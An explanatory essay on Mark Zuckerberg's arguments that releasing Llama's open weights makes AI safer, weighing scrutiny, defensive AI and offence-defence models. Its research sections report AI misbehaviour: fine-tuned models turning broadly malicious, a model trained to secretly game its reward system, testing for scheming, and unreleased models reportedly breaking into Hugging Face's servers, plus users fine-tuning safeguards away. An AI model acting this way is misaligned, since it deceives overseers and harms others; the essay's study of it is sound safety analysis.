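# Mark Zuckerberg's spoken arguments that open-weight AI is safer

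## Open weights, Llama and the interviews

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In February 2023 Meta began to release Llama, a family of large language models: AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and program. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally keep their strongest models on their own servers. Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, and between 2023 and 2025 Zuckerberg argued, often in long interviews, that doing so makes AI safer. He gave four main reasons:

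1. When anyone can examine and attack a model, more people find its flaws, and the model ends up safer than one that a company develops in private.
2. If strong AI is widely available, the people who protect banks, hospitals and governments will have better AI than most attackers, and attacks will fail more often.
3. Keeping American models secret would not keep them from China, which could steal them, and would mostly deny them to everyone else.
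4. A single company or government with AI far stronger than everyone else's would be a greater danger than AI that everyone has.

Dustin Moskovitz, who cofounded Facebook with Zuckerberg and now funds AI safety work, told Sharon Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that he thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions", though he did not oppose open models as such.

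### What it means to publish the weights

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. To set them, a training program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

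Training a large model is expensive, but copying it is easy. In the June 2023 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that training a state-of-the-art model took hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure. The largest model in the first Llama release had 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is about 130 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run or alter the model without asking permission.

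Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders use a closed model through a chat product or a paid interface for programmers, and the developer can refuse their requests, close their accounts, or change the model at any time. This control lets the developer cut off a customer who is planning a fraud, but Zuckerberg counts it as a drawback. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, from spring 2025, he complained that a closed provider can change its model overnight, which also changes a customer's app, or decline to answer a query it dislikes.

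Zuckerberg says "open source", a software term meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code. Llama fits this definition only loosely, because Meta published the weights and code but withheld the training data and attached conditions to the use of what it released. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, accused Meta of "polluting" it. According to Goldman, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, answered that nobody owns "these two English words".

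Fine-tuning and distillation also matter for the safety debate. Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of new examples. A law firm might use it to make a model better at legal work. Developers use it to install safeguards, training the model to refuse requests for help with violence or fraud, and they often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Distillation means training one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that a distilled model could keep perhaps 90 or 95 per cent of the original's intelligence at a tenth of the size.

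With open weights, the user decides which safeguards stay. Someone running the model at home can leave off the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Patel had raised this with Zuckerberg a year earlier in another interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, and Zuckerberg replied, "That's true." He expected most people to use the model as it came, and some people acting in bad faith to try to strip the protections out. People in this debate, including Zuckerberg, call such users "bad actors", a term that also covers groups and states that use AI to do harm.

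Meta also cannot take a release back. It can stop offering the file and publish a better version, but it cannot disable the copies on other people's machines and has no list of who holds them. A developer of open-weight models therefore has to judge the risks before release, because a dangerous ability discovered six months later is already in every copy.

### Llama from 2023 to 2025

In November 2022 Meta's researchers released Galactica, a model for scientific text, which cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. They shut it down after three days of criticism. Meta was therefore careful when it released the first Llama model in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and the company offered no commercial licence. Within weeks someone leaked the full model, and it spread across the message board 4chan and AI communities. Meta sent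 takedown requests to sites that posted it, an effort that Clegg told Goldman "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". In June 2023 Zuckerberg said that because Meta had shared the model with so many researchers, "it did leave the building".

Developers' response to Llama then pushed Meta towards openness. Volunteers rewrote the software so that the model ran on a laptop, and Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta had saved computing power by adopting their improvements. Developers also asked to build on the model. But two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to warn of fraud, malware and harassment. According to Goldman, the chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the research head Joelle Pineau argued for a wide release of the next version, while other executives asked how Meta would ever charge for a free product and what would happen if someone used it for a hacking spree. LeCun recalls that Zuckerberg settled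 the matter by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Zuckerberg said the smaller one was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. In *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, Rowan Cheung (2024) called it the first open frontier model (a frontier model is one of the most capable at the time). Zuckerberg described it as competitive with the leading closed models and ahead of them in some areas.

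In June 2023, Zuckerberg said he thought releasing Llama was reasonable partly because it was, by his estimate, about a tenth the size of the largest OpenAI and Google models. By July 2024 he could no longer say this. His other reassurance, that no existing model came anywhere near superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks), still held.

Llama 4 arrived in April 2025 with two small to mid-sized models, Scout and Maverick. A third, Behemoth, with more than 2 trillion weights, was still to come. Zuckerberg called Behemoth "our first model that's sort of at the frontier", which seems inconsistent with what he had said of the 405-billion model nine months before. Patel pointed out that Maverick ranked only 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Zuckerberg answered that such rankings are easy to game and that Meta judged its models by their value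 to users of its own products. Meta has since moved on to a family of models called Muse. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta openly released one of them, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to reach an agreement with Meta first. Goldman describes the limit as mainly a way to deter Meta's largest competitors. In both conversations with Patel, Zuckerberg explained it by saying that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon should not resell Llama without an arrangement that gives Meta a share. By 2025 the licence also required developers to display "built with Llama" and to begin the name of any model they trained from Llama with "Llama". By then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was publishing its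 models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Zuckerberg did not find Meta's terms onerous, but he said the company would have to reconsider them if they drove people to other models.

Llama's terms include an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. Military use was on the list, although Meta offered Llama to the US military in November 2024. These limits are legal, not technical. Zuckerberg said that people had generally respected the terms of the leaked first Llama, but his evidence was that no reputable company was trying to put it into a commercial product, which does not account for disreputable users.

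### The interviews

Zuckerberg made two of the four arguments, on scrutiny and on concentrated power, in the June 2023 conversation with Fridman, a few weeks before Llama 2 was released. He was confident about openness for the models of the day. He thought there was a good case for it with models closer to superintelligence too, but he had "not decided on that yet". Fridman interviewed him again in September, after the release, in *Transcript for Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg said that Meta had assessed Llama 2 rigorously, with red teaming (testers trying to make the model misbehave), and that the value of releasing it significantly outweighed the risks. He also said he did not want the world to end up with a single superintelligence.

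Zuckerberg said the most about safety in his April 2024 conversation with Patel. There he introduced the idea of stronger AI protecting systems against weaker AI, and gave his fullest spoken account of why he worries about one institution having far better AI. He also declined to promise that Meta would publish everything. He said that if a model showed a qualitative change in capability and Meta felt it would be irresponsible to release it, "then we won't".

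Two shorter interviews appeared on 23 July 2024. Emily Chang interviewed Zuckerberg for Bloomberg in *The AI Era of Mark Zuckerberg*, and Coconote has a transcript titled *Zuckaissance*. He told her that with open source "anyone can scrutinize the work", which pushes a developer to improve quickly. On China, he rejected the view that America should "lock it all down". He doubted that the US could stay five or ten years ahead, and thought a lead of six to eight months was a reasonable goal. In the other interview, he told Cheung that openness keeps the benefits of AI from being "locked into a handful of big companies", and he predicted a public backlash if only a few firms benefited.

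In April 2025 Zuckerberg raised a new theme, telling Patel that models carry the values of the place that made them, and that code written by a model with ties to a foreign government might contain planted weaknesses. The Stratechery interview, from the same spring, is almost entirely about business: Apple's restrictions on Meta's apps, the cost of computing, and why developers like models that nobody can take away from them.

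| Date | Interviewer | Occasion | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Fridman | Weeks before Llama 2 | Machine-made |
| September 2023 | Fridman | Launch of Meta's AI characters | Made by people, with a warning of possible errors |
| 18 April 2024 | Patel | Llama 3, same day | Edited by people |
| 23 July 2024 | Chang | Llama 3.1, same day | Apparently machine-made, on a third-party site |
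| 23 July 2024 | Cheung | Llama 3.1, same day | Edited excerpts |
| April 2025 | Patel | After the first Llama 4 models | Edited |
| Spring 2025 | Stratechery | Day before LlamaCon, Meta's Llama conference | Lightly edited |

One reason for caution is that nearly every interview took place on or near the date of a launch, when Zuckerberg, who both runs and controls the company, had a product to promote. The interviewers were mostly sympathetic. Fridman thanked him for releasing Llama 2, and Stratechery's interviewer was "quite grateful" for Meta's open approach. Zuckerberg was open about his commercial interest. When Patel asked whether he would publish a model that had cost ten billion dollars if it were totally safe, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

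These recordings are most useful when the interviewer asks a follow-up question. In April 2024 Patel asked how open models would stop somebody with a bioweapon, and Zuckerberg answered with an example from computer security. When Patel asked what would follow if bioweapons were different, Zuckerberg conceded, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He then called biological weapons a reasonable thing to worry about.

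The transcripts may not give Zuckerberg's exact words. The June 2023 transcript was produced by Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and has "punched" where he evidently said that Meta "punted" on the question of a commercial release. Editors also change the wording. A second transcript of the April 2025 conversation, listed on the podcast site Metacast as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, opens with slightly different words from the one on Patel's site. A single odd phrase in any of these transcripts is therefore weak evidence of what he said, though readers can rely on a point he makes at length or in several interviews.

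Zuckerberg could revise his written letters, unlike his spoken answers, and colleagues and lawyers presumably read them before he published, so they give the position Meta chose to endorse. For instance, the claim about Chinese theft is in the open letter he released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In his interview with Chang, published the same day, he talked about how long a lead America could hope to keep.

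## Whether public scrutiny makes a model safer

Zuckerberg took his argument about scrutiny from computer security. In June 2023 he told Fridman that open source software "tends to be more secure" because more people look at it and find its holes. He contrasted it with software "developed in a silo", whose makers rely on "security through obscurity": they hope attackers will miss a flaw because they cannot see how the program works. At the scale AI had then reached, he thought openness made "good alignment" more likely, meaning that the model would act as people intend. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

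1. Many people examine open source software, so they find more of its flaws than a private team would.
2. Hiding how a program works gives little protection, because attackers find flaws anyway.
3. Developers repair the flaws that people find, and the repairs reach users.
4. A language model with published weights is like open source software in all these respects.
5. So an open model is more likely to become safe than one developed in private, at least while models are far from superintelligence.

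Zuckerberg called the security advantage of open software "generally agreed upon". Later in the interview, he implied that flaws in open systems get repaired when he said that these systems "just get hardened". But he gave no argument that a model resembles ordinary software. When he returned to the subject, he spoke of having "the code out there", although the most important part of a Llama release is the weights.

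He also argued, more modestly and without relying on the comparison with software, that releasing models gives Meta "valuable feedback on security and safety". When Fridman asked what the company had learned from the first Llama, Zuckerberg said that outside groups, including one at Berkeley, had tried different sets of fine-tuning data, and that Meta could use their best ideas. He liked LeCun's suggestion that a large community might fine-tune a model together, as volunteers write Wikipedia, though he had not worked out how. The claim about feedback is plausible, but in that answer he did not name a safety problem that outsiders had found and Meta had then fixed.

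### What scrutiny has done for software

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were about half a second slower than they should have been. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a free compression tool used across Linux systems, and found that someone had planted a back door in it that would have let them run commands on other people's servers. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had done useful work on the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. Freund published his findings about five weeks after the first infected version came out, before it had spread to most servers. He was lucky to notice the delay, but he could trace its cause because he was free to examine every part of the system.

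Heartbleed is the standard example of a flaw that went unnoticed in public code. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The code never checked the stated length, so an attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for two years before a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Anyone could read the code, but hardly anyone had the job of doing so. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

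AI has since found many flaws that human readers missed. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Some of those programs, such as Linux and Firefox, are open source. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to find a way to steal files from anyone who visited a malicious page in Firefox, whose code had always been public.

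So the claim about software is true only if somebody with skill and time has a reason to look. Llama probably met this condition better than OpenSSL did, since it quickly became a common subject of university research. An obscure open model might get no more attention than a closed one.

### From source code to weights

People write source code for other people to read, so an expert who looks at the right few lines of OpenSSL can see that a check is missing. The largest Llama 3.1 model consists of 405 billion numbers, called weights, and reading through them would reveal nothing about when the model lies or what it refuses, because each behaviour depends on many weights that also contribute to other behaviours. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a trained model, can recover some of this structure, but nobody can audit a whole model the way they would audit a program.

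The xz attacker hid harmful code in what looked like compressed test files, which reviewers had little reason to open. All of a model's weights are similarly opaque. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes the computer scientist James Landay on models whose history outsiders cannot check: "We might not know what's in there".

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights give a user some insight into why a model gave a certain answer, but that the user also needs the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. By this standard, Llama allowed only part of the scrutiny that Zuckerberg's comparison implies, because it was released without its training data.

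Still, people find many software flaws without reading code, by feeding a program strange inputs until it breaks. Anyone can test a model this way, and someone who holds the weights can test it far more thoroughly. They can run millions of prompts without a provider cutting them off, record the model's internal activity on each one, and change parts of the model to see what happens. Publishing weights therefore does add scrutiny, mostly through experiments rather than reading.

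The comparison is weaker for repairs. OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version of their library on the day they announced Heartbleed. Many server owners were slow to install it, and a scan two months later still found about 300,000 vulnerable machines. But those owners had a strong reason to update, because the flaw exposed them. Someone who wants a model's help with fraud would rather avoid the fix, and if Meta publishes a version that refuses more reliably, that person can keep the old one or strip out the new one's safeguards.

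This matters less for accidental harm. A hospital whose model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug wants the better version and will probably install it. Zuckerberg's comparison therefore works fairly well for errors that hurt the model's own user, but badly for abilities that the user turns against other people. He did not distinguish between the two when he said that scrutiny made open systems both "safer and more secure", and many other people in the debate don't either.

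The repair may also be hard to define. OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed by checking the length of a message, and the library lost nothing of value. With a model, the harmful ability may be the useful one. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, points out that a model able to find and patch flaws for a defender could speed up attacks on unpatched systems. Nobody can remove that skill for attackers alone. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the skill in the weights.

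There is some evidence that developers can separate out dangerous *knowledge*. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text that would help with biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method also seems less suited to hacking, which relies heavily on general coding skill. A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article.

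Zuckerberg's point about secrecy goes back at least to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to AI, this is an argument against relying only on secrecy about how a model works. But companies with closed models also control access. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. These companies might reply that the weights are more like Kerckhoffs's key, which must stay secret, than his cipher. Outsiders also test closed models by constantly attacking them through their chat windows, and they publish what works.

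### What researchers have done with open weights

Researchers discovered what they call emergent misalignment in a closed model and also reproduced a weaker version of it in open models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The training contained nothing about ethics or power. On a set of chosen questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service for customers, without ever holding the model's weights.

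Outside researchers needed access to the internals of models to find out why emergent misalignment happened. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced it in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by training them on data such as bad medical advice. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. The smallest had only half a billion weights, so repeating the experiment takes little computing power.

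In a companion study, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model when it gave good and bad answers. The average difference is a pattern of numbers, called a direction, that the model adds to its calculations when it gives bad answers. When the researchers removed this direction, much of the bad behaviour went away, even in versions of the model that had learned that behaviour from different data.

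This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that outsiders with weights will learn useful things about alignment, but weaker evidence that they needed published weights to do so. In the same month, OpenAI's own researchers reported a similar investigation of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found internal features linked to the misbehaviour and showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely corrected it. A closed developer can evidently do this kind of work, but it cannot give sceptical outsiders a way to repeat it on the same model.

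In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing whether greater access to a model helps people find its flaws. At Anthropic, they trained a model with a hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the automated scoring system used in its training would reward, even where users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate did not belong. Four teams who knew none of this then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

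Only four teams took part, and the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights. Searching the data was one of the methods that worked, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. The result does suggest that an ordinary chat interface is a poor substitute for deeper access. But Anthropic had not published the model. It gave the teams what they needed privately, which is an example of vetted access, where a developer lets selected researchers examine a model under agreed conditions.

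Some research needs more than a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative describes a study of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full training data and copies of the model saved at different points in training, both of which Ai2 publishes. They could not have done the same study with Llama, because the finished weights that Meta released are not enough for it.

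Developers can also arrange a lot of scrutiny before they release a model. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned Inkling to see how dangerous somebody could make it. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. If the testers had found something alarming, the company could still have kept the weights private, which is no longer possible by the time public scrutiny of an open model begins.

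A serious weakness of vetted access is that the company decides who gets it. A firm might favour friendly researchers, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Automatic safeguards can also block legitimate work. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) recounts how unreleased OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards stopped it from examining the attack code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

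### Meta, Sutskever and the letter of July 2026

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent reports a March 2023 conversation with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4 without disclosing its size, design or training data. Sutskever said the company's earlier openness had been a mistake, and that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". He expected models to become so powerful that anyone who wanted to could quite easily use one to do great harm. He said that, for the moment, competition was a stronger reason than safety for withholding the details.

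Four months later, when Meta released Llama 2, the company took the opposite position. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes Meta's statement that developers and researchers could "stress test" the models and, as a community, quickly find and solve problems. Meta also said its own teams would learn from how others used the models and fix vulnerabilities. The company had also brought in outside testers before the release, so it did not rely on the public alone.

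The two sides were closer than they sound. Sutskever told Vincent there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, and that it would be good for more people to study the models. His answer was to give certain academic and research institutions access. He was thinking mainly about much more powerful future models, and Zuckerberg had not yet made up his mind about those. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that individual companies should not be making such decisions, and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

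Sutskever's prediction about "everyone" has not come true. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft coordinated the letter. OpenAI, which Sutskever had since left, signed two days later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

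Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who use open models, and most of the letter is about competition and customers' control. On safety, they repeat Zuckerberg's 2023 comparison with open source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They argue that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The auditing experiment gives this last point some support.

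The letter bearing NVIDIA's name also concedes the main difficulty with repairs, which is that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It responds that defenders need comparable models, but that argument is separate from scrutiny and does not make a released model easier to fix. The letter omits Zuckerberg's reservation about superintelligence. It opposes "premature restrictions" but names no level of ability at which a developer should stop publishing weights.

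Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denying ever having sought a ban. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest of its own. In the same post, Anthropic disputes that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and asks for mandatory pre-release safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The word "necessarily" slightly overstates the claim of the signatories, who wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety.

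In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the blogger Xe Iaso (2026) argues that, despite the denial, Anthropic's demands amount to a ban on open-weight models. The argument has some merit. A closed model can pass a safety test with its filters and account checks in place, but a fair test of an open model has to assume that some users will remove its safeguards. The same rule could therefore stop many more open models than closed ones. This is a reason to doubt that the rule is neutral, but an open model that fails such a test may really be more dangerous.

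Anthropic's proposal would not settle whether Zuckerberg was right about scrutiny. Testing before release can show what a model can do, and perhaps whether publishing it is too dangerous, but not whether thousands of outsiders working on the weights for a year would produce better safeguards than the developer and a few chosen testers. Answering that would require comparing how quickly people find and fix similar faults in open and closed models, and neither the signatories nor Amodei cites such a comparison.

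## Whether stronger defensive AI can contain bad actors

Public scrutiny may improve the next version of an open model, but someone who wants to commit fraud can keep using the old one. Zuckerberg accepts that some people will misuse open models, and he expects everyone else to contain them with better AI, or more of it. He developed this argument in conversation with Patel in April 2024 and added an important point in writing three months later.

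### The exchange with Patel

Patel asked what change in a model would make Zuckerberg hesitate to publish it. Zuckerberg said the behaviour mattered less than whether Meta could mitigate it. Patel objected that if the mitigation was fine-tuning, users could undo it. He imagined a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why somebody's smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true", which was a large concession because it meant a mitigation that works on Meta's own servers may not survive a release.

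Zuckerberg said that AI in the hands of one institution could be as dangerous as AI in everyone's, and used hacking to explain why. Software is full of security holes that nobody has found yet. Someone who travelled back a year or two, knowing all the holes found in the meantime, could break into almost any system. He thought a very intelligent AI might be in much the same position, because it could find those holes early.

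Zuckerberg's answer was that when open source software improves, banks, hospitals and governments can all adopt the better version, so "the world can get upgraded together pretty quickly". He expected widely available AI to make systems more secure in the same gradual way, until they held one another in check.

Patel asked how the existence of open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem with one. Zuckerberg returned to the example of hacking, saying that a person with a weaker AI who attacks a system protected by a stronger one "will succeed less". When Patel asked whether bioweapons were like that, Zuckerberg admitted that he did not know that every threat was. He said developers can try to leave certain knowledge out of a model's training, and other AI can help people understand the threat and balance it. If a sufficiently bad actor faced no such AI, he said, "that could be a risk".

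He then described Meta's experience with election interference. The governments that attempt it have excellent technology, and when Meta blocks one technique, they work out how and come back with another. Meta tries to improve its detection systems faster than they improve their attacks. Zuckerberg thought Meta was "at least winning that arms race currently".

This is his only evidence from experience, and it applies poorly to open models. Meta owns the network where the contest takes place. It can see the accounts, delete them and change the rules quickly, and a fake page that survives for a week usually does limited damage. A hospital has no such power over the people attacking it. Zuckerberg also gave Patel no figures showing who was winning, and Meta cannot count the campaigns it fails to detect.

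Two of Zuckerberg's arguments are also in tension. In the time-travel story, the danger comes from one party having better AI than everyone else, and the solution is for everyone to have the same AI. In his reply to Patel, safety depends on defenders having better AI than attackers. If Meta gives both the same Llama, it is not obvious why the defenders' AI would be stronger.

### What the letter of July 2024 added

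In his open letter published with Llama 3.1, which Billy Perrigo covered for TIME, Zuckerberg relied on public scrutiny to address unintentional harm and on computing power to address deliberate misuse. He argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

More computing power can indeed make the same model stronger in practice. The owner of a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once and give each one longer to work on a problem. A government could search all the software that runs a power grid for flaws, while a criminal with one machine searched a small part of it. The complete argument then needs four premises:

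1. Defenders have more computing power than the people attacking them.
2. They use it to protect themselves, and they do so in time.
3. In the area under attack, more computing power buys more protection.
4. Publishing a model's weights helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

Defenders as a group surely have more computing power than criminals. But criminals attack one organisation at a time, and a gang may well have more to spend on breaking into a rural clinic than the clinic has to spend on security. The clinic depends on larger defenders to develop security fixes and on its own staff to install them.

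Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power, and he thought AI-driven attacks would do the most harm in countries with young institutions and little money. Relying on large actors to check small ones offers those countries little protection.

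### One success in many attempts

Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, told TIME that "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to be lucky every time.

If an attack has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding and attackers make a thousand attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. If better defensive AI cuts the chance per attempt to one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts falls to about 10 per cent. That reduction is roughly what Zuckerberg means by "succeed less". But if cheap, capable models also let people make ten times as many attempts, the figure goes back up to about 63 per cent.

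If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this depends almost entirely on *p* times *n*, so stronger defence reduces the risk only if it lowers *p* faster than AI raises *n*. Open weights make *n* harder to control, because Meta cannot cut off someone who keeps trying.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt. Real attacks often aren't independent. If a thousand people try the same flaw and the target has already fixed it, they all fail, and the true risk is well below 63 per cent. If attackers learn from each failure, as the governments in Zuckerberg's election example do, the risk is higher. The damage from a single success also matters. A bank can absorb one successful fraud, but one release of a contagious engineered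 virus could kill people in every country.

### The offence-defence balance

Researchers use the term offence-defence balance for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more, which is close to what happens when a developer gives everybody a better model.

They illustrate it with a simple model of the search for software flaws. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, and each searches independently of the other. The defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker is left with, on average,

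*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies their formula to a program with ten flaws, first with equal effort on both sides and then with a defender who makes twice the effort, like the large institutions in Zuckerberg's letter.

| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws, equal defender | Usable flaws, defender with twice the effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
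| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put little effort into finding flaws, more effort by both helps the attacker, who begins to find flaws the defender has missed. As their effort keeps growing, the defender finds so many that the attacker has fewer and fewer left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A defender who puts in twice the effort still goes through the phase that favors the attacker, but it is milder and ends sooner.

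In the long run this favours Zuckerberg's argument, with some conditions. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought AI would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They called the short-run effect ambiguous. They also showed that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. This favours open models, since an attacker and a defender who both run Llama will presumably find many of the same flaws.

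The pattern does not hold everywhere, but it is likely where defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and where fully covering a point stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence would probably not meet these conditions. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, so when both sides add missiles, more of the attacker's get through. They left pathogen attacks for later work.

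Publishing information can also shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's view that publishing code tends to help defenders, for much the same reasons Zuckerberg gives, whereas an army gains very little from publishing a map of its minefields because outsiders have little to teach it.

### Marginal risk

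How much a release helps attackers depends on what they could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
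2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six of them incomplete. One of the paper's 25 authors was Meta's Joelle Pineau, but the paper does not defend every open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had already made vast numbers of these images with open models, and good defences looked hard to find.

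The February 2024 paper rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for such searches, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for them. The rating depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. These assumptions are close to Zuckerberg's premises, so the paper gives those premises little independent support.

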